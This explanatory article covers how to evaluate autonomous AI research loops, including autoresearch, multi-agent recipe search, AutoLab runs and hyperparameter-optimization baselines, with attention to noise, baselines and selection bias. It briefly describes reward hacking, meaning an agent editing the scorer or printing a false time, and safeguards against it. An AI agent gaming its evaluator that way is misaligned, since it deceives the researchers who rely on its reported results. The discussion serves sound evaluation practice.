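# How to evaluate autonomous AI research loops: what to measure beyond the final score

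## What an autonomous research loop is and what it records

An autonomous research loop is a software system in which an AI agent runs one experiment after another without a person choosing them. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files, writing code and running programs. It proposes a change, edits the code, runs the experiment, reads the result and proposes the next change. Machine learning is the natural first field for such loops because its experiments can run entirely on a computer and produce a number within minutes or hours.

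A loop that runs overnight leaves a final score and a record of everything it tried. Researchers disagree about how much of that record an evaluation should consider.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known loop is autoresearch, released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. It consists of about 630 lines of Python (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*) and trains a small language model on a single graphics processor (GPU).

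According to its project description, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) has three files that matter. The first, prepare.py, contains the data preparation and the evaluator, which measures results and which the agent may not change. The second, train.py, contains the model, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights) and the training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, program.md, contains a person's plain-English instructions for how the agent should proceed.

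The score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. Lower is better. The evaluator takes −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, adds these values up, and divides by the text's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps scores comparable when the agent changes the model's vocabulary.

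Every experiment trains for exactly five minutes, which allows about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 in a night. The fixed time makes experiments on one machine comparable whatever the agent changed. But results from different machines are not comparable, as Karpathy notes, because a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes.

A fork of *autoresearch* for Apple computers reproduces the brief, with some added rules about speed. The agent first runs the training script unchanged to get a baseline. Then it edits train.py, saves the version in Git (a tool that tracks versions of code), runs it and reads the score. The agent builds on the new version if the score improved and otherwise goes back to the previous one. Either way, it adds a line to a log with the version, the score, the peak memory use, a short description and a label (keep, discard or crash). The brief forbids the agent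 from stopping to ask whether to continue, since the user may be asleep.

The keep rule leaves room for judgment. According to the brief, an improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth 20 lines of ugly code, but the same improvement is worth keeping if it comes from deleting code. The ban on changing the evaluator is only an instruction, and the agent edits the same script that prints the score, so the score can be trusted only if the agent follows the brief.

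The loop runs long enough to produce a lot of evidence. VentureBeat reported that one overnight run completed 126 experiments and a later two-day run went through about 700 changes.

Other researchers soon built on the same cycle. An agent brief in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses the same file names and keep-or-revert rule, and adds a line that specifies what the agent may see of the validation data. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a single agent tests one hypothesis at a time, reads its log at the start of every session and ends its turn as soon as it submits a job. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents shares one history of requests, measurements and notes, and no agent waits for the job it started to finish.

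### One trial, step by step

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, May 2026) describes a larger loop and documents it unusually well. Several agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, work at the same time on the training recipe, which is the code and settings that produce a trained model. Each agent has a specialist role, with instructions to work on one part of the recipe, such as the optimizer or the data. The researchers compute gains against the starting recipe, the version from which the search begins.

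The unit of the whole exercise is the trial: one submitted experiment, with a hypothesis, a code change, a measured result and a status. A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fixed start, and usually contains many trials. On Parameter Golf, a language-model task, a trial goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and rules, opens a fresh session. The agent receives fixed instructions for the task and its role, plus a message drawn from the shared trial record. The message gives the best score so far, a leaderboard, a summary of earlier hypotheses and their outcomes, and the ten most recent trials.
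2. The agent picks a base for its edit. This is normally the best recipe so far, but the agent can also return to the code of an earlier trial.
3. The agent edits the training file. It can search the web, check the syntax and estimate the size of the finished submission as often as it likes, because none of this uses a GPU.
4. It submits the trial with a one-sentence hypothesis, the change in score that it expects, and the number of the trial it built on.
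5. The harness checks syntax and size again and sends the job to eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, which train and evaluate the model while the agent waits.
6. A program outside the editable code reads the output, assigns a status and adds a row to the record. The agent sees the row. Its instructions are to stop there unless the result points to a specific next edit.

A submitted trial can end with any of nine statuses. A keep is a valid trial that beats the best score so far, and it becomes the new base. A discard is a valid trial that doesn't beat the best score. The other seven mean that the trial has no eligible score, each for a different reason: a crash in training, a failure before any GPU time, a submission over the size limit, too much training time, too much evaluation time, accuracy below the required level, or a bookkeeping fault in the harness itself. Autoresearch has only "crash" for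 experiments that break. The finer labels matter because the next agent reads them and should respond differently to a trial that missed the size limit by a few bytes than to one that never started.

### The three tasks

Ning and colleagues ran this loop on three public tasks. Parameter Golf is an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits in a very small file. NanoChat-D12 trains a 12-layer language model with nanochat, the larger Karpathy codebase that autoresearch is also based on. CIFAR-10 Airbench96 is a contest to see how quickly a program can learn to classify small photographs.

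| Task | Score | Budget for one trial | Legality checks | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte on a fixed set of web text; lower is better | 10 minutes of training and 10 of evaluation on eight H100 GPUs | Code and compressed model together stay under 16 MB; the official evaluation path produces the score | 1.0810 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE, a combined score on a set of language tests; higher is better | 90 minutes of training on eight H100 GPUs | No downloads during the trial; a protected program extracts the score from the log | 0.1618 |
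| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Training time in seconds; lower is better | Ten fresh training runs on one GPU, each about 25 to 27 seconds | Mean accuracy of at least 96%; a script outside the recipe does the timing | 26.356 |

The tasks constrain the agents in different ways. In Parameter Golf, an idea can improve prediction and still fail because it takes up too many bytes. In NanoChat-D12, time is the main constraint, so faster code leaves time to train on more text. In the CIFAR-10 task, almost any shortcut saves time, and the difficulty is keeping accuracy above the threshold.

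In all three tasks, the scoring sits outside the code that the agents edit. This guards against reward hacking, which is raising the measured score in a way that defeats the task's purpose, such as printing a false time. The group also audited the edits in NanoChat-D12 and CIFAR-10 and found none that touched the scoring files. For Parameter Golf, whose log had an older format, it inspected saved copies of the code instead.

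The group measured the starting scores for NanoChat-D12 and CIFAR-10 by running the unmodified recipe for each on its own machines, but it took the starting score for Parameter Golf from the public leaderboard. Some of the gain on Parameter Golf could therefore reflect a difference in hardware or random seeds, though comparisons between trials within the run do not have this problem.

### What the log keeps

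Each row of the released log lists the role that proposed the trial, the hypothesis, the parent trial, the status, the score and its difference from the previous best. It also lists the training, evaluation and total times in seconds, the size of the packed submission and any notes from the harness. The shared trial record, which Ning and colleagues call "lineage", adds summaries of code changes and crashes for the agents to read.

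This is much more than most papers publish about their failed experiments, but an outsider cannot reconstruct everything from it. The archive includes code for kept trials and final recipes, but not the full code of the other submissions, the complete prompts, or the raw output. The list of released fields does not include each agent's predicted change in score, which would have shown how well the agents anticipate results. The log also covers only submitted ideas, so if an agent considers five edits and submits one, the other four are not recorded.

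### What "autonomous" covers

Before the search began, people chose the tasks, built the evaluators, wrote the prompts and background files, and divided the recipe into roles. All of this stayed fixed once a reported run had started. According to Ning and colleagues, nobody then chose a proposal, edited a recipe, overrode a score or repaired a failed trial in any of the 1,197 trials of the three main runs or the 600 further trials in comparison runs. The harness also stops runs automatically, by default after 48 hours or after four hours without a keep.

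Autonomy here refers only to the search, not to the preparation for it. The distinction has some practical importance because the prompts already contain research advice. The architecture agent, for example, is told that past successes in its area came from structural changes and that adjusting a single number is mostly noise, so when it proposes structural changes, it is partly following directions. The reported totals also exclude the computing time the group spent developing the harness and prompts.

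### Two neighbouring methods

Hyperparameter optimization is the older technique that most resembles a research loop. Hyperparameters are the settings that a person fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). An optimization program tries different values for a fixed list of settings and uses the scores to choose the next values. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) builds such a list for autoresearch by extracting 14 settings from train.py and giving each a range, for instance 4 to 24 layers. A classical algorithm can try any combination of the 14, but it cannot add a new component to the model, as an agent that edits the code can.

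Critics of autoresearch said that it did little more than rediscover AutoML, the family of automatic tuning methods that includes hyperparameter optimization. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that an agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He is right that agents can do this, but that doesn't establish how often they do. The line between tuning settings and rewriting code is also sometimes unclear. For example, one of the 14 settings is the pattern of short and long attention windows, which determines how much of the earlier text each layer can use. Ning and colleagues count a change to that pattern in NanoChat-D12 as a program rewrite because it moved layers of the model onto a faster attention routine.

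Other systems produce a written paper. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), generates ideas, runs experiments, writes a manuscript and reviews it. It also contains a loop, since it searches through many versions of its experiments, but the group tested the manuscripts, which human reviewers judged. Three papers went to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference, and one scored above the average threshold for acceptance. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit the papers. A research loop like those built by Karpathy or by Ning and colleagues needs no manuscript, because its output is the improved recipe and the record of trials that led to it.

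### What there is to evaluate

Evaluators can use such a trail to judge how much compute the loop used, how much the score improved, what kinds of change the agents proposed, how the work was divided among agents, software and people, and what happened after a trial failed. For compute, Ning and colleagues put the upper bound for their 1,500 Parameter Golf trials at 4,000 GPU-hours.

Views differ on which of these an evaluation needs. The simplest view is that the measured score is enough, because a fixed evaluator has already determined whether the recipe improved. The brief for *autoresearch* gives the agent essentially that goal. Ferreira and colleagues take the more demanding position that a loop must beat a search baseline, a simpler method such as random search with the same task and budget. Others worry that hundreds of trials against the same validation data will fit its quirks, so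 they want the gain to hold on a held-out test with data not used in the loop. VentureBeat reported that a user raised this concern with Karpathy soon after the release. Ning and colleagues treat the final score as a prerequisite and also study the course of the run through process measures, which are computed from the whole sequence of trials. Still others apply the standard of a journal or conference, that research should yield new findings supported by good evidence, which a better recipe may not contain.

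## The view that the measured score is enough

On the simplest view, evaluating a research loop means running the submitted code under fixed conditions and recording the score. The score does not depend on a reviewer's taste or on how well an agent describes its own work. Measuring it takes almost no extra work, because the loop already has to score every trial to decide what to keep. And a recipe that trains a model faster is useful to whoever runs it, even if the agent copied a known trick or got lucky.

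According to Kahn, Karpathy wrote that a swarm of agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

A public score also allows comparison with people. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, argues that shared challenges are useful evidence because researchers can compare agents' contributions with human progress over time. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on one such challenge, which was to reach a target validation loss in as few training steps as possible. Two agents did about 10,000 runs, and the better one, using Anthropic's Opus, needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. The step counts determine who holds the record, but they don't include the compute used, which was about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs for a 2% improvement.

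### Karpathy's 11%

Karpathy's own result is the best-known argument for this view. In the two-day run of about 700 changes, his agent found 20 that helped, and together these made a larger model train 11% faster. The 11% comes from nanochat's *Leaderboard*, a log of the fastest ways to train a language model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. An entry must beat GPT-2's CORE score of 0.256525 on eight H100 GPUs, and training time decides the ranking.

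The agent searched for changes on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to the 24-layer model on the leaderboard. With the changes, the larger model needed less text to reach the same level, so he cut the training data from 9.5 tokens per parameter to 8.7. Training time fell 10.9%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Five identical runs averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, well above the threshold. Karpathy decided against shortening the training further because the validation loss, at 0.71808, was only just below the previous record's 0.71854. He later reported on Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch had cut the time to 1.65 hours.

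This is good evidence because the target stayed fixed, the starting time was public, and the gain held on a larger model than the one the agent had searched on. But even this leaderboard considers more than the score. Its rules require that a change work for models of other depths, and the maintainers may count code bloat against an entry.

### The starting point changes the percentage

A percentage gain also depends on its starting point. Karpathy's 11% is measured from the previous record of 2.02 hours. nanochat's record table lists the project's own first run, in January 2026, at 3.04 hours. Measured from that run, the drop to 1.80 hours is 41%, but people made most of it. A new training dataset alone cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, more than three times the reduction from the agent's 20 changes.

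The same choice comes up in the three tasks of Ning and colleagues. Besides the starting scores, their paper lists other reference scores, and these give quite different percentages:

| Task | Final score | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 1.0722 bits per byte | Starting recipe, 1.0810 | 0.81% |
| Parameter Golf | 1.0722 bits per byte | OpenAI's naive baseline, 1.2244 | 12.4% |
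| NanoChat-D12 | 0.2244 CORE | Starting recipe, 0.1618 | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 25.1464 seconds | Starting recipe as the group timed it, 26.3560 | 4.59% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 25.1464 seconds | Time reported by the recipe's developer, 27.3 | 7.9% |

Using the 12.4% figure for Parameter Golf would credit the agents with work that earlier entrants had done. The starting recipe was already 0.1434 bits per byte better than the naive baseline, and the agents improved it by another 0.0088. Using the 7.9% figure for CIFAR-10 would be worse, because over 40% of the apparent gain comes from a change in timing procedure. The same code took 27.3 seconds under one procedure and 26.4 seconds under the other.

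The three percentages measure different things, so the 38.7% on NanoChat-D12, by far the largest, is not directly comparable with the other two. Bits per byte cannot fall to zero, since no model can predict text perfectly, and on a well-tuned recipe even a good idea may improve the score by only a fraction of a percent. The NanoChat recipe had much more room to improve. A trial is allowed to train for 90 minutes, but according to nanochat's documentation, a 12-layer pretraining run takes about five minutes on eight GPUs. The unmodified recipe ran more slowly on the group's machines, but it probably still left much of the 90 minutes unused. The total gain was 0.0626, of which 0.0549 came after the agents started using spare time to train on more text.

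The starting score of 0.1618 also comes from a single run, and CORE is noisy. When Karpathy ran one 24-layer recipe seven times in March 2026, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.005. The noise may be different for a 12-layer model, but if it is similar, the average starting score could easily be 0.157 or 0.167, which would make the gain 43% or 34%. The recipe clearly improved, but the measurement isn't precise enough to justify reporting the gain as 38.7%.

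Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, tried autoresearch on internal company data and reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments overnight, according to Kahn. He had told the agent to improve both quality and speed, and without a starting score or a unit, nobody outside the company can tell what the 19% refers to.

### One run is not enough

Noise affects the final score as well as the starting score. Three of Karpathy's seven identical runs fell short of the GPT-2 threshold, although the average of all seven passed it, so someone who had trained the model only once could easily have rejected a good recipe.

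Agents add variation of their own, because the same model can try different ideas on each attempt at a task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Beyond Final Scores*. In June and early July 2026, they ran seven models three times on each of 36 tasks, for a total of 756 runs. The study cost about $100,000 in model use.

The tasks come from a benchmark called AutoLab. Of these, 7 involve developing a model, 15 optimizing a software system, and 10 solving a puzzle or similar challenge. The other 4 involve CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. The agent starts with working but deliberately poor code and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it, depending on the task. All seven models used the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, so that differences in tools would not affect the comparison.

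Each run ends with a score between 0 and 1. For each model and task, the group took both the mean of the three runs (avg@3) and the highest of the three (best@3), then averaged over all tasks:

| Model | avg@3 | best@3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.739 | 0.790 | 0.051 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.682 | 0.757 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.652 | 0.750 | 0.098 |
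| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.587 | 0.729 | 0.142 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 0.572 | 0.674 | 0.102 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.502 | 0.668 | 0.166 |

The gap between the best and worst models is 0.237 on avg@3 but only 0.122 on best@3. Weaker models can sometimes find a solution nearly as good as the leader's, but they do so less often. Second place also changes, from GLM-5.2 on avg@3 to GPT-5.5 on best@3. Li and colleagues also score the course of each run, but the outcome scores alone show that a ranking from single runs would be unreliable.

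The average score is what someone should expect from one run, and best@3 is what they should expect if they run the system three times and keep the best result. An inconsistent model will tend to have a higher best@3 than a consistent one with the same average, because a wider spread raises the maximum. The best score also rises with the number of attempts, so one system's best of three shouldn't be compared with another's best of ten.

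One run costs an estimated average of $89.9 with Claude Opus 4.7, $33.0 with GLM-5.2, $16.5 with GPT-5.5, $4.3 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $3.9 with LongCat 2.0. Three runs of GPT-5.5 therefore cost about $50, and the best of the three scores 0.772 on average. One run of Opus costs about $90 and scores 0.739. If a reliable evaluator can pick the best run, GPT-5.5 is the better buy. The estimates ignore the discounts that providers give for input text they have already processed, so actual bills may be lower. They also exclude the cost of the computers that ran the experiments.

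The gap between models also depends heavily on the type of task. On avg@3, it is 0.150 for the puzzles and 0.403 for CUDA. But there are only four CUDA tasks, so each model's CUDA score comes from 12 runs, and a few failures could change it a lot.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

An average over 36 tasks is only possible if they share a scale, since one task may measure seconds and another accuracy. Evaluators solve this by normalizing, which means expressing each result relative to known reference points. A simple formula is

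normalized score = (agent − start) / (reference − start)

where "reference" is the result of an expert's solution. An agent that changes nothing gets 0, and one that matches the expert gets 1. AutoLab's evaluators also use the starting code and an expert's solution as reference points. The result depends on both choices. A poor starting point makes the first gains easy, and a weak expert solution makes a high score easy, so an average of 0.7 does not mean that an agent is 70% as good as an expert.

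Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, built five tasks from research papers published in 2025, keeping each paper's data, evaluation scripts and older baseline methods but removing the new method. They use a different formula for the normalized score, dividing the agent's score by the score of the removed method. An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task.

This ratio is easy to misread because it ignores the starting point. On a continual learning task, where a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best ratio was 0.94, but its best accuracy was 80.4%, below the 86.8% of the baseline it was given. The published method, which had been removed, had 88.0%. Submitting the baseline unchanged would have given a ratio of about 0.99. If the baseline counts as the start, the first formula gives the agent's accuracy a normalized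 score of about −5. On an image and text retrieval task, the best ratio was 0.96, and that result was also worse than the baseline overall.

The one result above 1 was a run that scored 1.07 on a task about explaining the predictions of time-series models. It reached 1.27 times the published result on one of the task's two measures but 0.87 times on the other, where it also fell below the baseline. So the agent beat the published method only if both measures count equally.

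Garikaparthi and colleagues themselves point out the problem with high ratios, and they separately count how often the agent beat the baseline on the main measure, which was in 1 of 15 runs. Across the five tasks, the mean ratio was 0.39 and the mean of the best ratios was 0.76, so here too a single lucky run gives a very different impression from a typical one.

### Picking the luckiest trial

Even with a well-chosen starting point, a loop that tries hundreds of changes and reports the best one tends to overstate its gain. Two training runs of the same recipe usually get slightly different scores, partly because each random seed gives the model different initial weights, so a change can produce the best score so far without improving the recipe.

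Suppose an agent makes 200 edits that have no effect, and the score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of the 200 scores will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations better than the mean. The winning recipe will then look about 0.0027 better than the start, even though the edits did nothing. This error grows slowly with the number of trials, from about 1.9 standard deviations for 20 trials to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

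The log of such a search would even look like progress. When no edit matters, every score so far is equally likely to be the best, so the first trial has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of setting a new record, and so on. Over 200 trials, these chances add up to an average of about five kept edits.

A lucky record can also make the loop reject real improvements. If the current record is 0.0027 too good, the loop will keep an edit that truly improves the score by 0.001 only if its measurement is also lucky, by at least 1.7 standard deviations, which happens less than 5% of the time.

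The loop that Ning and colleagues built can keep changes that scored better by luck, because it keeps any change that improves the score, however slightly. The full Parameter Golf run kept 36 changes in 900 trials. Noise alone would produce about six, so the agents almost certainly found some real improvements. But the average kept change improved the score by only 0.00024, and one late change moved it from 1.072251 to 1.072246. In NanoChat-D12, the last kept change raised CORE from 0.2241 to 0.2244, which is far less than the spread between Karpathy's identical runs. The paper gives only one score for the final recipe in each task, so some of the late improvements may be luck.

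The official Parameter Golf contest has a stricter rule. According to a guide on Mintlify, a new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction error equal to about 1.44 bits. Entrants must also submit enough runs to show this improvement at p < 0.01, meaning luck alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. The guide converts the margin to 0.0072 bits per byte, which is probably too high because language-model losses in nats are usually per token and a token often covers several bytes. The agents' total gain of 0.0088 exceeds the margin either way, but a single score cannot meet the requirement for repeated runs.

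Evaluators can correct for selection from noise by rerunning the winner on fresh seeds and discarding the score that made it the winner. In the example with 200 useless edits, the new runs would show an average gain of zero, because the luck of the first run does not carry over. Evaluators also need to rerun the starting recipe in the same way. With five runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √(2/5), or about 0.0006, so a true gain of 0.0027 would be easy to distinguish from noise. If evaluators rerun the top ten candidates and choose the best of those, the choice again depends partly on luck, and the final candidate needs another set of fresh runs.

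Karpathy's check comes close to this. The agent selected its changes on the 12-layer model, so the five runs of the 24-layer model were not used to select them. Those runs had an average CORE 0.012 higher than the seven runs of the previous record, despite shorter training. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference. The check tested the 20 changes together, so some of them may have no effect. Repeating runs with new seeds also cannot show whether a simpler search would have found the same gain, or whether a recipe has adapted to its validation data or exploits a fault in the evaluator.

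For CIFAR-10, Ning and colleagues average ten training runs per trial, which reduces the noise. But the winner is still the best of 97 trials, and its accuracy of 96.008% barely meets the required 96%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so over ten runs the margin is eight correct answers out of 100,000. Ten more runs on fresh seeds would take about four minutes of training on one GPU and give a better idea of whether the recipe meets the requirement.

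## The view that a loop must beat cheaper search

Even when a gain holds up on fresh seeds, some researchers credit the agents only with the part of it that random search, a classical optimizer or a good default configuration would not have reached on the same budget:

credit = gain of the loop − gain of the search baseline

How much credit an agent gets depends heavily on the baseline. In the comparison on autoresearch by Ferreira and colleagues, the starting recipe scored about 0.991 bits per byte. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 lowered this to 0.9770, a gain of 0.0140. Random search reached 0.9873, so the agent's advantage over it was about 0.010, or roughly three quarters of the agent's total gain. A classical optimizer called TPE reached 0.9768, slightly better than the agent, so the agent gets no credit when TPE is the baseline.

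### How classical methods choose the next trial

Random search draws a value for each setting from its allowed range and ignores all earlier results. It is the weakest baseline in common use, and a loop that cannot beat it has learned nothing useful from its experiments.

TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into those with the best scores and the rest. For each setting, it estimates how common each value is in the two groups. It then draws candidate values that are common in the best group and tries the one that is most common there relative to the rest. If the best trials mostly had 10 to 12 layers and the others had anywhere from 4 to 24, the next trial will probably have 10 to 12.

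CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples configurations from a normal distribution and tracks its center, its overall width, and which settings tend to vary together. After each round of trials, it moves the center toward the configurations that scored best and stretches the distribution in the directions that improved scores. If a higher learning rate only works with a larger batch size, CMA-ES can detect this relationship from the scores.

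None of these methods reads the code or has any information about what a learning rate is.

### Nine methods on autoresearch

Ferreira and colleagues published a comparison of nine methods in March 2026. They gave each method the same starting recipe and 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and ran it with three seeds.

The four classical methods are random search, TPE, CMA-ES, and SMAC, which predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Another four rely on a language model. Two of these are versions of LLAMBO, in which the model predicts scores inside a classical optimizer. The other two are agents, one that picks values for the 14 settings extracted from train.py and one that rewrites train.py itself. The ninth method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and the group repeated some of them with stronger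 models.

| Method | Language model | Can change | Mean best score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| TPE | none | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | any code in train.py | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| SMAC | none | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 |
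| CMA-ES | none | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | any code in train.py | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Code-editing agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | any code in train.py | 0.9826 | 0.0004 |
| LLAMBO, as in its paper | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 0.0041 |
| Random search | none | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| LLAMBO, library version | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9882 | 0.0012 |
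| Settings agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

The settings agent did worse than random search and barely improved on the starting recipe. It hardly explored, as its values for a setting typically varied by 3.5% of the allowed range, compared with about 20% for TPE.

The paper concludes that editing code narrows the gap to classical methods but does not close it, even with Opus 4.6. Three seeds are too few to support this conclusion. TPE and the Opus agent are tied, since the gap between them is 0.0002 and the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 0.0019.

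Ferreira and colleagues have since added seeds, newer Claude models and a caveat about the original three-seed results. By May 2026, the order had reversed, but the result was still a tie, with the Opus 4.6 code-editing agent averaging 0.9753 and TPE 0.9755. The settings agent's weak result also depended on the model, since Opus 4.6 averaged 0.9757 in the same role.

Centaur had the best score. CMA-ES proposes a configuration for every trial, but in 30% of trials the language model receives the proposal, a description of the distribution CMA-ES is sampling from, and the recent results, and can substitute its own values. CMA-ES updates on the result either way. In one trial that set a new best score, CMA-ES had proposed long attention windows in every layer and a batch size of 61. The model changed these to short windows, which need less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware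 better. When Qwen3.5-27B could override 80% of trials, the score rose to 0.9902, which is worse than CMA-ES alone.

Whether the hybrid beats TPE in general is less clear. With eight seeds each, the hybrid's advantage using Opus 4.6 had a p-value of 0.055, and the hybrid using Opus 4.7 had a slightly worse average than TPE.

The 24 hours cover only training, not the time and money spent running the language model. TPE needs almost no computing to choose a trial, whereas the code-editing agent had to write out the complete training file about 300 times. If the agent only matches TPE for the same GPU time, it therefore takes more time and money overall.

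### When the default does the work

A baseline comparison can also be unfair if the agent has a better starting point. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026), Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues tested a language-model advisor on eight small classification datasets, with five seeds for each. The advisor seemed to have a head start, with 88.7% accuracy after one evaluation, compared with 86.7% for TPE and 83.7% for random search.

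The 88.7% came from a fixed default configuration that a person wrote. Like earlier systems of this kind, the loop tests that default before the language model proposes anything. Over the next 11 evaluations, the proposals from the model (Claude Haiku) raised the cross-validation score, which guided the search, by 0.40 percentage points, but they did not improve the score on held-out test data.

The group then gave random search the same default. The advisor was 0.20 points ahead of random search after two evaluations and 0.37 points behind after 12. On one dataset, the advisor stayed close to the default at 73.3%, while random search found a configuration with 82.4%. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max, both reached 82.0% on that dataset.

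These datasets leave any optimizer little room to improve on the default, since nearly every method ended within about a point of it on the other seven. We can therefore learn little from the study about training language models, but its control applies to any loop. Evaluators should start every method from the same recipe and report that recipe's score before any improvement, as Ferreira and colleagues did.

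### A search space is also human work

Defenders of agents reply that the classical methods had help too. A program extracted the 14 settings from train.py, but people had written the file with its important numbers at the top, and the researchers set the ranges by hand. Choosing a range of 4 to 24 layers, for example, takes prior knowledge of what works, so part of the search was already done. The classical methods could also only adjust the listed settings, so they could not have found a new loss function.

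*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that try to improve published models on scientific benchmarks, with eight H200 GPUs and 12 hours for each run. On six benchmarks, it compares Claude Opus 4.6 with full freedom to the same agent on the same budget when it could only tune existing hyperparameters, using random search and TPE.

| Benchmark | Gain with full freedom (mean of four runs) | Gain from tuning only | Had the source paper tuned its model? |
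|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.5% | 0.2% | Yes |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1% | 2.7% | No |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | 7.5% | 3.5% | No |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | 11.6% | 1.4% | Yes |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% | Yes |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% | Yes |

Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, but only around a tenth on the three benchmarks with the largest gains. DART-Eval and TIDMAD are also the two benchmarks whose source papers had not tuned the model. A search baseline therefore looks stronger when the starting recipe has not been tuned, so an evaluator should report whether it had been.

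On Mars-Bench, the agent replaced the detection model with a better one. A person could have added the choice of model to the search space, and a classical optimizer might then have found much of the same gain. On PFDelta, the agent rewrote the training objective, a change that is harder to include in a search space in advance. It made this change in only two of four runs, but the other two still improved the result by about 30%.

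Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, object to using autoresearch as a test because it involves five-minute runs of a single script, not a research repository. Their benchmark uses ten real repositories and a scale on which the original algorithm scores 0.1. Submissions that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, and the others averaged 0.126. This fits the defenders' reply, but the benchmark compares submissions with the unmodified code, so it doesn't show what TPE would have scored.

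If agents can write any code, the fairest simple baseline may be one that also writes code. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) proposes asking the loop's language model for many independent programs, with no feedback between attempts, and keeping the best. Comparing a loop with this baseline shows how much the loop adds to what the model already knows, which a comparison with TPE cannot show.

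### Newer models

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun with recent models. It replaced the goal in Karpathy's setup with nine others, such as the smallest model or the shortest training time that keeps the score below 1.05 bits per byte. It tested six agent harnesses with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and gave each search up to 100 experiments. TPE also had up to 100 experiments, but was restricted to a predefined list of settings.

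TPE came last against the Opus 5 harnesses on all nine goals. The table shows four of them. Sequential Search is a simple harness that tries one change at a time and keeps it if it helps, much like autoresearch.

| Goal (lower is better) | Start | TPE | Sequential Search, Opus 5 | Sequential Search, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, millions | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Training tokens to reach the threshold, millions | 399 | 388 | 152 | 224 |
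| Training time to reach the threshold, seconds | 600 | 510 | 210 | 330 |
| Peak training memory, GiB | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

These differences are far too large to be noise, but they don't contradict the earlier tie, because the goals are different. The agents found changes such as reusing one block of weights in every layer, which greatly reduces the number of parameters. Reusing weights this way is much less obviously useful for the original task of lowering the loss in five minutes.

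TPE also beat some of the agents. It found a smaller model than two of the six GPT-6 Astra harnesses did, and achieved faster responses to long prompts than three of them. Chen and colleagues rank TPE only against the Opus 5 harnesses, but the raw results are comparable because all searches started from the same program.

Sequential Search finished second overall with both models, ahead of several systems that use teams of agents or evolving populations. Evaluations of complicated harnesses should therefore include a baseline in which a simple loop runs the same model.

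### Which budget to match

"The same budget" can mean the same number of trials, the same GPU time or the same amount of money, and these can favor different methods.

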